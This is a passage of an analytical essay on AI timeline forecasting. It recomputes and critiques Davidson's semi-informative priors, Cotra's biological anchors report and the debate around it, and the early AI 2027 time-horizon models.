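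The absence of TAI so far limits how high the result can be, but not how low. However high the first-trial probability, the yearly version with one virtual success can't give more than 16/80, or 20%, but a low enough first-trial probability can make the result arbitrarily small. The absence of TAI constrains a compute forecast in the same one-sided way.

Davidson similarly concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 tends to keep the chance of AGI by 2036 below 15%, but can't justify putting it below about 5%. Anyone who gets 1% from this model must have believed before research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

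### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four groups of past or possible achievements. Davidson considered the most relevant group to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build, and listed 11 successes of this kind, with a median time of 75 years. This list leaves out failures, so Davidson took 1/300 as a conservative estimate, 1/50 as an optimistic one and 1/3000 as a lower bound.

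Technologies that transform work and society are much rarer. If only the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions count, and such events are likelier in years with more technological progress, the first-trial probability should be below 1/130. A third argument sets an upper limit of 1/100, because a higher probability, applied to every transformative technology that scientists are working on, would predict too many arrivals per decade. The best data are on notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 each year, but Davidson considers this comparison the least informative because proving a conjecture probably isn't much like building AGI.

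The prior therefore reflects some evidence and isn't arbitrary, but that evidence supports a wide range of values. A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/3000 gives 0.5%. Davidson calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction.

Davidson also sometimes worked backwards, using views about what chance of AGI would be reasonable to constrain the inputs. For example, if someone starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible, a first-trial probability of 1/10 means that the 64 failures would raise that belief to 67%. Davidson found this implausible and took it as a reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20. This is a sensible way to catch a bad prior, but it means that Davidson chose the inputs partly by judging the outputs.

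### Counting trials in research effort or compute

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives a year with ten researchers the same weight as a year with ten thousand. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, or in the compute of the largest training run. To connect these definitions to the yearly one, Davidson assumed that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, and gets one trial a year. AI research has been growing at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so it gets about two and a half trials a year.

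To define a trial in terms of compute, Davidson had to estimate how much growth in compute was equivalent to a given growth in research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while total AI research roughly doubled. Davidson rounded this to five doublings of compute for each doubling of research, which makes a trial about a 23% increase in compute.

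The compute count starts from the amount of computing one dollar would buy in 1956 and runs to the roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model. To project it to 2036, Davidson assumed that computing would become 100 times cheaper and tried two budgets for the largest training run, $100 million and $100 billion. The next table applies the formula to these trial counts. The answers are within about a percentage point of Davidson's published ones.

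| Trials measured by | Failures by 2020 | Trials from 2020 to 2036 | *p* = 1/1000 | *p* = 1/300 | *p* = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 64 | 16 | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| Research effort | 159 | 40 | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| Compute, $100 million run | 193 | 37 | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| Compute, $100 billion run | 193 | 69 | 5% | 12% | 19% |

Counting compute makes the first-trial probability less important. With the larger budget, a tenfold change in that probability changes the forecast by a factor of three and a half instead of six, because there are 193 failures to set against the 299 imaginary ones, rather than 64. The failures also have more effect, cutting the middle estimate from 19% to 12%. But the forecast also depends on the spending projection, which nearly doubles it, and on the exchange rate between compute and research. If one doubling of compute were worth as much as one doubling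 of research, the 12% would become 22%.

Defining a trial as a percentage increase is also an assumption. It spreads the probability over orders of magnitude, much as a bell curve over log10 FLOP does. Davidson justifies it by citing an economic model in which further progress takes more and more research, and by pointing out that nobody knows even roughly how much effort developing AGI will take.

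Davidson also set the compute version using figures from biology. In one variant, trials begin at 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks, and the chance of success reaches 50% by 10^41 FLOP, an estimate of the computation in evolution. The same formula then counts trials in orders of magnitude of compute, as *m*/(20 + *n* + *m*). GPT-3 had already covered 2.5 orders of magnitude, so the chance by 2036 is 13% with the small budget and 22% with the large one. In another variant, trials begin at the amount of compute a dollar bought in 1956, and the 50% point is 10^24 FLOP, the computation in a brain over 30 years. The chance by 2036 is then 9% with the small budget and 16% with the large one.

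Oddly, the variant with the far higher requirement gives the higher chance, because it starts at 10^21 FLOP and so discards nearly all the failures. Starting in 1956 keeps them, which lowers the chance because someone who expected AGI by 10^24 FLOP should have been fairly surprised not to see it by 2020.

None of these variants can make good use of an upper bound on the requirement, because the model always leaves a long tail. If a forecaster rules out anything below 10^20 FLOP and is 90% sure that 10^40 is enough, the model with one virtual success has to put more than half of the probability below 10^23 to leave only 10% above 10^40. For such cases Davidson recommends a prior that is flat over the exponent. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's original posting gives an example with 80% of the probability spread evenly from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP and 20% above that. Each order of magnitude starts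 with 4%, which rises to about 4.5% after the range GPT-3 had already covered is removed. By 2036, the small budget covers another 3.3 orders of magnitude, which gives a 15% chance, and the large budget covers another 6.3, which gives 28%.

### The combined estimate

Davidson combined the versions by giving each an initial weight, then lowering the weight of those that had given AGI by 2020 a high probability. The weights on the different kinds of trial come from intuition. The main inputs and results are below.

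| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, yearly | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

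Failures can also affect the forecast by changing how much weight each first-trial probability gets. If a forecaster starts with equal weights on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the 64 failures shift the weights to 7%, 36% and 56%, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. Most of that fall comes from the lower weight on 1/10, which few people would have defended anyway. Within Davidson's preferred range, this reweighting changes the forecast by less than a percentage point.

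In the shorter summary *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson ranks the inputs in order of importance: the first-trial probability, the definition of a trial, the projections of research and compute, and the start date. The number of virtual successes matters so little that he mostly leaves it out of the summary. In the yearly version with a first-trial probability of 1/300, halving the virtual successes lowers the result from 4.2% to 3.6%, while moving the start date to 2000 instead raises it to 4.8%.

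The lower part of this ranking depends on the baseline. With Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance from 20% to 43%, because it discards most of the failures that had lowered the estimate from an optimistic prior. An analyst who varied one input at a time from that baseline would conclude that the start date matters a lot.

### Objections and replies

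The most common complaint is that AI research isn't a series of trials with a constant chance of success. AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, and progress builds on earlier progress. A commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a visual guide to the report, argued that there is no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one whose probability helps predict later trials, and called the prior "useless".

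Davidson discusses this objection most fully in a reply to a review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, and the report makes three responses to it. First, a forecaster can choose a later start date to skip the years when success was impossible. Second, a forecaster can use a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own series of trials. Third, a forecaster can drop the trials and directly assume the distribution over total effort that they produce. Davidson argues that any other reasonable distribution with similar inputs would change the answer by less than a factor of two.

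The version with several achievements partly supports this. If AGI requires 100 achievements, and the chance of finishing within the first century of research stays at 25%, the chance by 2036 is 6.9% instead of 4.2%. Finishing becomes much less likely in the early years and somewhat more likely in the later ones.

But the versions agree only because the person in isolation doesn't know how many achievements remain. Davidson also considered the case where that person does know, applying Laplace's rule to each achievement. The chance by 2036 is then 20% if one achievement remains, 4% if two remain, and 0.8% if three remain. This calculation exaggerates the effect by assuming that the achievements are independent. Even so, a single piece of information about the state of the field can matter more than 64 years of failure or a tenfold change in the first-trial probability.

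Another reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single probability measure, because it gives a 50% chance of heads both to a coin known to be fair and to one whose bias is completely unknown. The reviewer thought that spreading weight over several priors partly addressed this. The virtual successes also help, since they represent how firmly someone holds the first-trial probability, but the final probability doesn't show them. An 8% chance looks the same whether it rests on good statistics or on four weak analogies, so the 1% to 18% range is the more informative result.

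In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson complained about presentation. He contrasted ideal mathematics papers, which make their assumptions clear at the start, with papers whose scattered assumptions readers have to dig for. Davidson's summary lists the four main inputs, but other choices are harder to find, such as the 4.3% growth rate for a typical field. Doubling that rate, which would still be within the range for individual fields, lowers the central estimate for research effort from 8% to 5%.

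### Use as a starting point

Davidson defends the exercise as a starting point, to be adjusted up or down using evidence about AI itself, and as a complement to more detailed models. One way to test this is to calculate how strong that evidence would have to be. To move from 8% to an even chance of AGI by 2036, a forecaster needs evidence that is 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't.

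The prior doesn't settle much by itself. As with the origin of life, people can agree on the strength of the evidence and still reach different conclusions if their priors differ. If progress in AI favours, by a factor of ten, AGI arriving by 2036, Davidson's low, central and high estimates of 1%, 8% and 18% become 9%, 47% and 69%.

The central estimate is also a weaker check on other compute forecasts than it seems. The compute-based versions get 30% of the weight, and 25 of those 30 points go to variants that use biological figures. These variants use the evolution estimate and the projections of computing prices from the biological anchors report. Only the versions based on years and research effort are largely independent of that report.

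Davidson calculated in advance that if 2025 ended without AGI, as it did, the central estimate for the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Raising 4.6% to an even chance requires evidence with a Bayes factor of about 21. If 2026 also ends without AGI, the version that treats each year as a trial, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the remaining ten years.

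Compute has grown much faster than the cautious projection. The $100 million budget implied a largest run of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2036, and developers have already reached roughly that level. Ten more years of growth at 0.4 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, starting from 10^27 FLOP today, would give an 8% to 13% chance of AGI under the same exchange rate and first-trial probability. The extra failures since 2020 barely lower this estimate because the projected growth in compute adds so many more trials.

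These updates leave out what AI can do, which for many people is the most important evidence. In 2021 Davidson expected this evidence to lower the near-term estimates, since AI was nowhere near humans at tasks such as writing a novel or doing scientific research. That argument is much weaker now, and someone applying the framework today might well raise the estimates instead.

Other forecasts from the same organisation gave earlier dates. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalled the semi-informative timelines as significantly longer than those in the biological anchors report, and the takeoff model's as significantly shorter. The takeoff model's published percentiles put the chance of full automation by 2036 between 20% and 50%. The difference doesn't show that Davidson changed position, because the models use different information. Open Philanthropy, now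 called Coefficient Giving, has since added a note to Davidson's report that some of its content may be outdated.

A better test of the first-trial probability would use other technologies. Davidson suggested listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, applying the method to each, and checking whether those given a 10% chance arrived about 10% of the time, but he left this to future research. Without such a test, the first-trial probability depends on how a forecaster interprets four analogies, and the other inputs can't correct for a bad interpretation.

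## The dispute over the biological anchors report

Davidson compared AGI with earlier technologies, while Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with biology. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. The estimate is a probability distribution that combines six hypotheses, weighted by judgement, so the report is a good test case for the charge that such forecasts restate their assumptions.

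### The six anchors

The lifetime anchor assumes that training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs by the age of 32. At 10^15 FLOP a second for a billion seconds, that is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this estimate by a factor of 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because existing models need much more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

The evolution anchor is based on the total computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra estimated this at 10^25 FLOP per second for 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 FLOP.

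Three neural network anchors extrapolate from current machine learning. They assume a model that performs about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, meaning a second of experience at human speed. This is ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain. The training compute is then

*F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

Here *F* is the computation per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. *K* and α (about 0.8) describe how the number of training examples grows with the model's size. *H* is the effective horizon, roughly the amount of experience needed to determine whether a change in the model's behaviour helped. The short-horizon anchor assumes a horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes, the medium one up to about 12 days, and the long one up to 32 years. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

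The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but gives the model only about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome.

| Anchor | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33.5 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 10^34.5 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
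| More than any anchor | none given | 10% |

Cotra set the weights partly from the top down. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, and an 80% chance for the long-horizon anchor's compute or less. She then judged the four anchors that required less compute than the long-horizon anchor, which got the 15% that remained of the 80%. She called this division "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". When she announced the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she wrote that she had focused more on the framework's structure than on particular numbers.

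### Where the width comes from

The variance of a mixture has two parts. One is the average variance within the anchors, and the other is the variance between their centres. If anchor *i* has weight *w*, centre *m* and standard deviation *s*, and *M* is the weighted average of the centres, then

variance = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ² + Σ *w*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ − *M*)²

The medians above can serve as the centres of the distributions, but Cotra shows most of the spreads only as graphs. The lifetime and evolution anchors each include an adjustment with a standard deviation of about 5 OOMs. For the neural network anchors, the spread has to be inferred from how much probability Cotra removed to account for the absence of TAI. Cotra removed all probability below 10^23 FLOP, none above 10^27, and a gradually falling share in between. This removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution, which is how much a bell curve centred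 on 10^31 would lose if its standard deviation were about 4.5 OOMs.

The next table uses 4.5 for all three neural network anchors, since Cotra built them the same way. It uses 5 for the lifetime and evolution anchors and a guess of 3 for the genome anchor, which she describes as narrower. The calculation rescales the weights to leave out the 10% above all the anchors and uses the distributions before the cutoff.

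| Anchor | Contribution to variance within anchors | Contribution to variance between anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Short horizon | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Genome | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Medium horizon | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Long horizon | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Evolution | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Total | 19.8 | 12.7 |

The total variance is 32.5, which gives a standard deviation of 5.7 OOMs. Disagreement between the anchors accounts for 39% of the variance. This share is 35% if the neural network anchors have a spread of 5 OOMs, and 43% if they have a spread of 4. If all six anchors had the same centre, the standard deviation would still be about 4.4 OOMs. The weights therefore widen the distribution, but most of the width comes from the spread that Cotra gave each anchor.

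The lifetime and evolution anchors have a sixth of the rescaled weight but contribute over 60% of the variance between anchors. Cotra found these two the least convincing as central estimates.

### How far the forecast moves

Cotra published a conservative and an aggressive version alongside the best guess. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects the results.

| Chance of TAI | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
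|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The median is 2090 in the conservative version and about 2052 in the best guess. The two versions use different settings for the projection as well as the requirement, so the weights alone don't explain the difference.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* tests the projection separately. It keeps Cotra's requirement distribution but replaces her figures for computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experienced forecasters answered questions about AI and other risks. The superforecasters' median answers lower the chance that TAI is affordable by 2050 from about 46% to 20%. Their most aggressive answers give 32%, and their most conservative ones give 7%. Changing only the projection can therefore change this forecast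 a great deal.

The published percentages also allow a test of the weights. For the mixture to give 18% by 2036 and 46% by 2050, effective compute has to reach about 10^30.4 FLOP in 2036 and 10^34.7 in 2050, measured in terms of 2020 algorithms, which is growth of about 0.3 OOMs a year. The table keeps those two levels fixed and changes the weights. It treats every anchor as a bell curve with Cotra's soft cutoff and always leaves 10% of the probability above all the anchors. The results are approximate because the table applies one rate of algorithmic progress to every anchor, whereas Cotra used several.

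| Anchor | Chance by 2050 if dropped | Chance by 2050 if it is the only anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 44% | 81% |
| Short horizon | 39% | 69% |
| Genome | 44% | 59% |
| Medium horizon | 46% | 45% |
| Long horizon | 51% | 20% |
| Evolution | 51% | 9% |

Dropping any single anchor changes the 2050 figure by at most seven percentage points. Weighting all six equally changes it by about one point, to 47%, and raises the 2036 figure from 18% to 21%. Someone who knew nothing about the anchors' relative merits would have reached nearly the same forecast as Cotra.

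But this stability depends on the anchors being spread fairly evenly on both sides of the middle. Changes that all push in the same direction have a much larger effect. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the compute required by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but she could see how someone might put it closer to one in three. If the weights on the anchors that require less compute shrink in proportion and the evolution anchor gets the difference, the chance by 2050 falls from 46% to about 25%, and the chance by 2036 from 18% to 8%. A reader who accepted every anchor and every projection could therefore halve the near-term forecast while staying within the range Cotra considered reasonable.

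### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that none of these numbers constrains the real requirement. He wrote the essay as a dialogue with imagined versions of Hans Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

Yudkowsky argues in the essay that the arrival of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph the first but know almost nothing about the third. The human brain gives them one data point, the amount of computation evolution needed using very different methods. Yudkowsky compares this to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the date when computers first had a 20-watt power supply. Machines use energy differently from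 brains, and he expects them to use computation differently too.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky (2021), then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered that a power-based forecast would interest him if AI improved systematically as it used more power for computing, showed insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like power levels, and began succeeding at vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of a brain's. He thought computation came much closer than power to meeting these conditions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay also argued that compute deserved the most attention in a forecast, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few.

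Yudkowsky also objected to the report's treatment of algorithms. He expected whoever built AGI to use a different method, not a faster version of the one Cotra described. Cotra did assume that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement about every two to three years, but Yudkowsky thought that this assumption failed when applied to the past. It would imply that progress since 2006 had reduced the requirement by a factor of about 50, so researchers should have been able to reproduce the deep learning results of 2021 with 2006 techniques and 50 times the compute, which he considered absurd.

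Scott Alexander addressed this point in a 2022 assessment on Astral Codex Ten. He saw new methods as ways to use less compute for something already possible. Cotra's term for algorithmic progress measures that saving, and he thought the result wasn't very sensitive to the term. In the approximate version of the model used above, doubling algorithmic progress from 0.12 to 0.24 OOMs a year moves the median from 2052 to about 2043. A single breakthrough worth five orders of magnitude would bring it forward by about 16 years if it came early enough. These changes are large for anyone planning around the date, but small compared with the gap between the conservative and aggressive versions. Alexander left the wider question open, and in his title he called the method a trick that "might or might not work".

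### The thirty-year rule

Yudkowsky also noted that the report's 2020 forecast had a median of about 2050, or thirty years away. Charles Platt had joked decades earlier that people always predict strong AI thirty years from the time of writing. Yudkowsky suggested that the model's "tunable underdetermined parameters" had made it possible to reach the usual thirty years.

The sensitivity results show that the model has enough freedom for this. The conservative version's median is 38 years later than the best guess's, while the aggressive version gives nearly an even chance by 2036. When Marius Hobbhahn reworked the spreadsheet to assume less compute relative to the brain and faster algorithmic progress, most of the probability moved from 2035–2045 to 2025–2035. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he explained that he had also adjusted the anchor weights in his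 personal estimate to account for wars, pandemics and other disruptions outside the model. He told readers to ignore those weights and look only at the final distribution. Hobbhahn was open about this and wrote that he hadn't set out to shorten the timeline, but it shows how easily a forecaster can use the weights to account for things unrelated to biology.

The fact that Cotra could have tuned her model isn't evidence that she did. Equal weights give almost the same median as hers, so she didn't need unusual weights to reach 2050. The adjustments inside the anchors, such as the three OOMs added to the lifetime figure, leave more room for tuning. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that the model's results were close to her overall view at the time, though that view had moved around a good deal. She may have changed her view because of the results, or she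 may have chosen inputs that seemed sensible given what she already believed. Rerunning the model can't show which happened, but a record of her inputs and beliefs from before she saw the output would help.

Karnofsky doubted that Platt's rule described past forecasts very well. In the comments, Matthew Barnett fitted a straight line to a collection of these forecasts and agreed that the line gave a wait of more than 30 years for a forecast made in 2020. When he left out predictions for dates after 2100, the line came closer to the rule, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Karnofsky's median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and settled on 15 or less.

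He also thought that being grouped with earlier forecasters wasn't much of an insult. In his view, Moravec's 1988 forecast of roughly 2010 to 2020 compared well with the common view that AI was nowhere close, and it would look even better if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect. This is a fair answer to the claim that biological forecasts have always been useless, but it doesn't show that Moravec's reasoning was sound, since any guess of a few decades would have done about as well.

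### Does uncertainty mean a later date?

Near the end of the dialogue, a character called Humbali argues that anyone who might be wrong about a short timeline should move towards a distribution with more entropy, meaning one that is more spread out. A wider distribution over future dates usually has a later median. Humbali concludes that a humble forecaster should prefer Open Philanthropy's date to Yudkowsky's.

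Yudkowsky replies that this argument proves too much. A forecast with a median of 50,000 years has more entropy than either forecast, but it implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which most people would call wildly overconfident.

The mathematics supports him. Among distributions over waiting times with a given mean, the exponential has the most entropy, equal to 1 + ln(mean) nats when time is in years. This entropy keeps rising with the mean, so maximising it can't determine what the mean should be. An exponential with a median of 30 years has an entropy of 4.8 nats, while one with a median of 50,000 years has 12.2 nats and gives a 98.6% chance of no AGI within a thousand years. The result also depends on the scale used for time. With a bell curve over the logarithm of the wait, moving the centre from 30 years to 300 leaves the entropy unchanged,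 so Humbali's argument gives no reason to prefer the later date.

Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy didn't argue like Humbali, but Cotra still had to represent ignorance somewhere. Within each neural network anchor, she spread the horizon length evenly over its logarithm. Applied to the whole range from one second to 32 years, that method gives a median horizon of about nine hours. Spreading the probability evenly over the number of seconds gives a median of 16 years, which would raise the compute requirement by 4.2 orders of magnitude and delay the date by about 14 years at the growth rate implied above. The logarithmic scale is easier to defend for a quantity that ranges over nine orders of magnitude, but biology doesn't require it.

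### A bound or a forecast

Karnofsky mainly replied that Yudkowsky had misread the model's purpose. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the criticisms people had made of the method but still found it useful. The model estimates when developers could afford one brute-force route to TAI. If someone finds a cheaper route first, TAI comes sooner. On this reading, a 46% chance of TAI by 2050 is something like a minimum, and Yudkowsky's prediction of a cheaper method supports the bound.

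This works only if the brute-force route succeeds. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the report's key assumption is that a trained model using about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative. Yudkowsky thought scaling up the GPT architecture of the time would most likely stop helping not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that architecture, with decades of further innovation, would probably be enough. He acknowledged that people could reasonably disagree, but complained that Yudkowsky had spent little of his essay on the point.

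Cotra treated the model's output as a rough central estimate, not only as an upper bound. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, she said that the estimates should be too late if there are routes that need less compute. But she expected the model to be too optimistic for dates around 2025, because developers would also need data, testing and regulatory approval. For dates around 2075, she expected it to be too pessimistic, because researchers would probably have found another path by then. She acknowledged that settling on a central estimate meant mentally combining many considerations that a fully transparent analysis would have kept separate. She assumed that the corrections roughly cancelled, so readers have no explicit adjustment to vary, such as the fraction that Epoch AI's Direct Approach used to turn its upper bound into an estimate.

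A bound is also less useful to some readers than an estimate. Karnofsky accepted that readers who expected TAI soon for other reasons would find no argument in it for changing their minds. He had in mind readers who thought TAI was nowhere close. *Forecasting transformative AI* reports what may be the important result for them: nearly every version of the model gives a high probability of TAI this century, and even the conservative version gives 60%. That conclusion is much less sensitive to the weights than the median is, although it still depends on the brute-force route working.

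Some commenters remained unconvinced. One objected that human research and evolution search for intelligence so differently that the compute needed for one has little bearing on the compute needed for the other, and that the model uses many assumptions to reach a weaker conclusion. Karnofsky replied that this difference doesn't by itself refute the guess that human research will need no more compute than evolution did. He granted that the argument relied on shared intuitions and a lot of guesswork.

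Another commenter worried that developers would lack suitable training data and environments for transformative tasks, however much compute they had. A third pointed out that a user could represent this in the spreadsheet by raising the probability that the compute required exceeds all the anchors from 10% to 25%, a value that Cotra had also called defensible. This lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2050 from 46% to 38%. The chance falls by eight points rather than 15 because only about half of the probability moved above the anchors had been assigned to dates before 2050.

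### How to combine the anchors

David Roodman, an economist, reviewed a draft in April 2020. His main criticism, in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of Cotra's "ecumenical" approach of mixing the competing anchors. He pointed out that when two bell curves describe the same quantity, Bayesian reasoning combines them into a single bell curve. Its centre is an average weighted by precision (the inverse of the variance), so narrower estimates count for more.

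The choice of method makes a large difference. If the six anchors were independent measurements of the requirement, with the spreads used above, the combined distribution would be centred on 10^34.1 with a standard deviation of only 1.7 OOMs.

| Method | Centre | Width (OOMs) | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mixture | 10^34.5 | 5.7 | 18% | 46% |
| Precision weighting | 10^34.1 | 1.7 | 2% | 58% |

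The centre of the forecast hardly moves, but most of the near-term probability disappears, so the forecast for the next decade or so is very different even with the same six anchors.

A reply to Roodman defended the mixture on the grounds that Cotra offered the anchors as rival hypotheses. If she had meant the evolution anchor as a measurement, she would have corrected it for the ways engineers can outperform evolution, but she left it high as a soft upper bound. This seems right, and precision weighting also wrongly assumes that the anchors are independent. Four of the six use the same estimate of the computation a brain-sized model performs, and the lifetime anchor uses the estimate of the brain's computation on which that one is based. An error in the brain estimate would affect all five, but the precision formula would count them as five separate confirmations. A mixture avoids that false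 confidence, but it can't become narrower when the anchors agree, so collecting more biological comparisons wouldn't by itself reduce the uncertainty.

Nuño Sempere raised a narrower problem with the evolution anchor. Cotra counted the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution would need both, and Sempere thought leaving out the second could understate the total by many orders of magnitude. Cotra had partly anticipated this kind of criticism. She thought engineers could improve on evolution with smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness, but she left the anchor unchanged as "an easy fudge", in part because she might have underestimated evolution's computation in other ways.

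Sempere's objection hardly affects the median date. The evolution anchor contributes only about one of the 46 percentage points of probability by 2050, so putting its requirement out of reach would still leave a probability of about 45%. The objection matters much more to the claim that the anchors provide an upper bound. Karnofsky put the chance of TAI this century at about 50% on the evolution anchor alone, and that would fall sharply if the true requirement were 10^46 or 10^50 FLOP. Cotra's 90% confidence that some anchor is high enough would also need a new defence.

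### What biology contributes

Rerunning the model can show how much the forecast depends on the weights, the method of combining the anchors, and the estimate of evolution's compute. It can't test Yudkowsky's central claim, because any choice of weights rests on the assumption that either one of the anchors gives the compute required for transformative AI or all of them are too low.

Another test is to replace the six anchors with an almost featureless prior that spreads 90% of the probability evenly over the exponents from 27 to 41 and puts the rest higher. With the same projection, the chance of TAI would be 22% by 2036 and 49% by 2050, compared with Cotra's 18% and 46%. Yudkowsky's criticism holds up well on this point, since the detailed estimates of horizons, parameters and genomes make little difference to these two numbers.

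The anchors could still be relevant, because the forecaster needed some basis for the two limits. The lower limit can be set with little biology, since 10^27 FLOP is also where Cotra stopped treating the absence of TAI as evidence. The upper limit comes from evolution, and raising it from 10^41 to 10^45 FLOP lowers the chance of TAI by 2050 from 49% to 38%.

Evidence that compute and capability are related in both animals and machines would be a better reason to trust the anchors. Cotra noted that her framework implied the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this wasn't obviously inconsistent with what people saw, but that is weak support because there was no agreed way to compare a language model with a bee. In his essay, Yudkowsky thought the theory failed a similar test, since computers far more powerful than a spider's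 brain hadn't matched a spider's agility. In 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded that Cotra's assumptions had mostly fared better than her critics', even though a date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible.

If biology mainly adds an upper limit to the forecast, the evolution anchor deserved the closest scrutiny, but Cotra wrote that she had spent less time thinking about it than about any other hypothesis.

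## The dispute over the AI 2027 timeline models

By 2025 forecasters could start from measurements of AI systems instead of from biology. METR, an organisation that tests these systems, had measured how quickly time horizons were growing from one model to the next. Forecasters could extend that trend to a horizon that seemed long enough for some milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did this for AI 2027, its April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027.

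*Timelines Forecast*, by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic (2025), presents the two models behind the scenario's dates. Their milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. This milestone is narrower than TAI, but it matters in the scenario because such a system would greatly speed up AI research.

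### Two models built on time horizons

The simpler model extends METR's trend. It uses the horizon at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time, not 50%, and counts a year as 2,000 hours of work. These are the main inputs, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Current horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
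| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doubling times stay constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each takes 10% more | 10% | 10% |

The model then adds a few months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and shortens the estimated time to account for AI's increasing help with AI research.

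This model has the same structure as a compute-based forecast, except that its requirement is measured in hours of human work instead of FLOP. Compute enters indirectly, because the model measures progress in months at the 2024 pace and lets that pace vary. The AI Futures Project later said that this unit had worked like effective compute. Lifland's prior over the requirement is very wide, with the top of its interval almost 14 doublings above the bottom.

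The second model, called benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then estimates how many months each remaining obstacle will take, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback. Lifland gave this model more weight. Its median was 2028 with his estimates and 2027 with Jurkovic's. It was 2032 with those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that its forecasters then moved their overall median to 2033, partly because governments might intervene and leading labs might stumble.

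Forecasters using the same model differed by five years, which is good evidence that their judgements matter. The simpler model's results are odder, because Lifland's required horizon is 80 times Jurkovic's, yet both median forecasts fell in 2027.

### How the curve fixes the date

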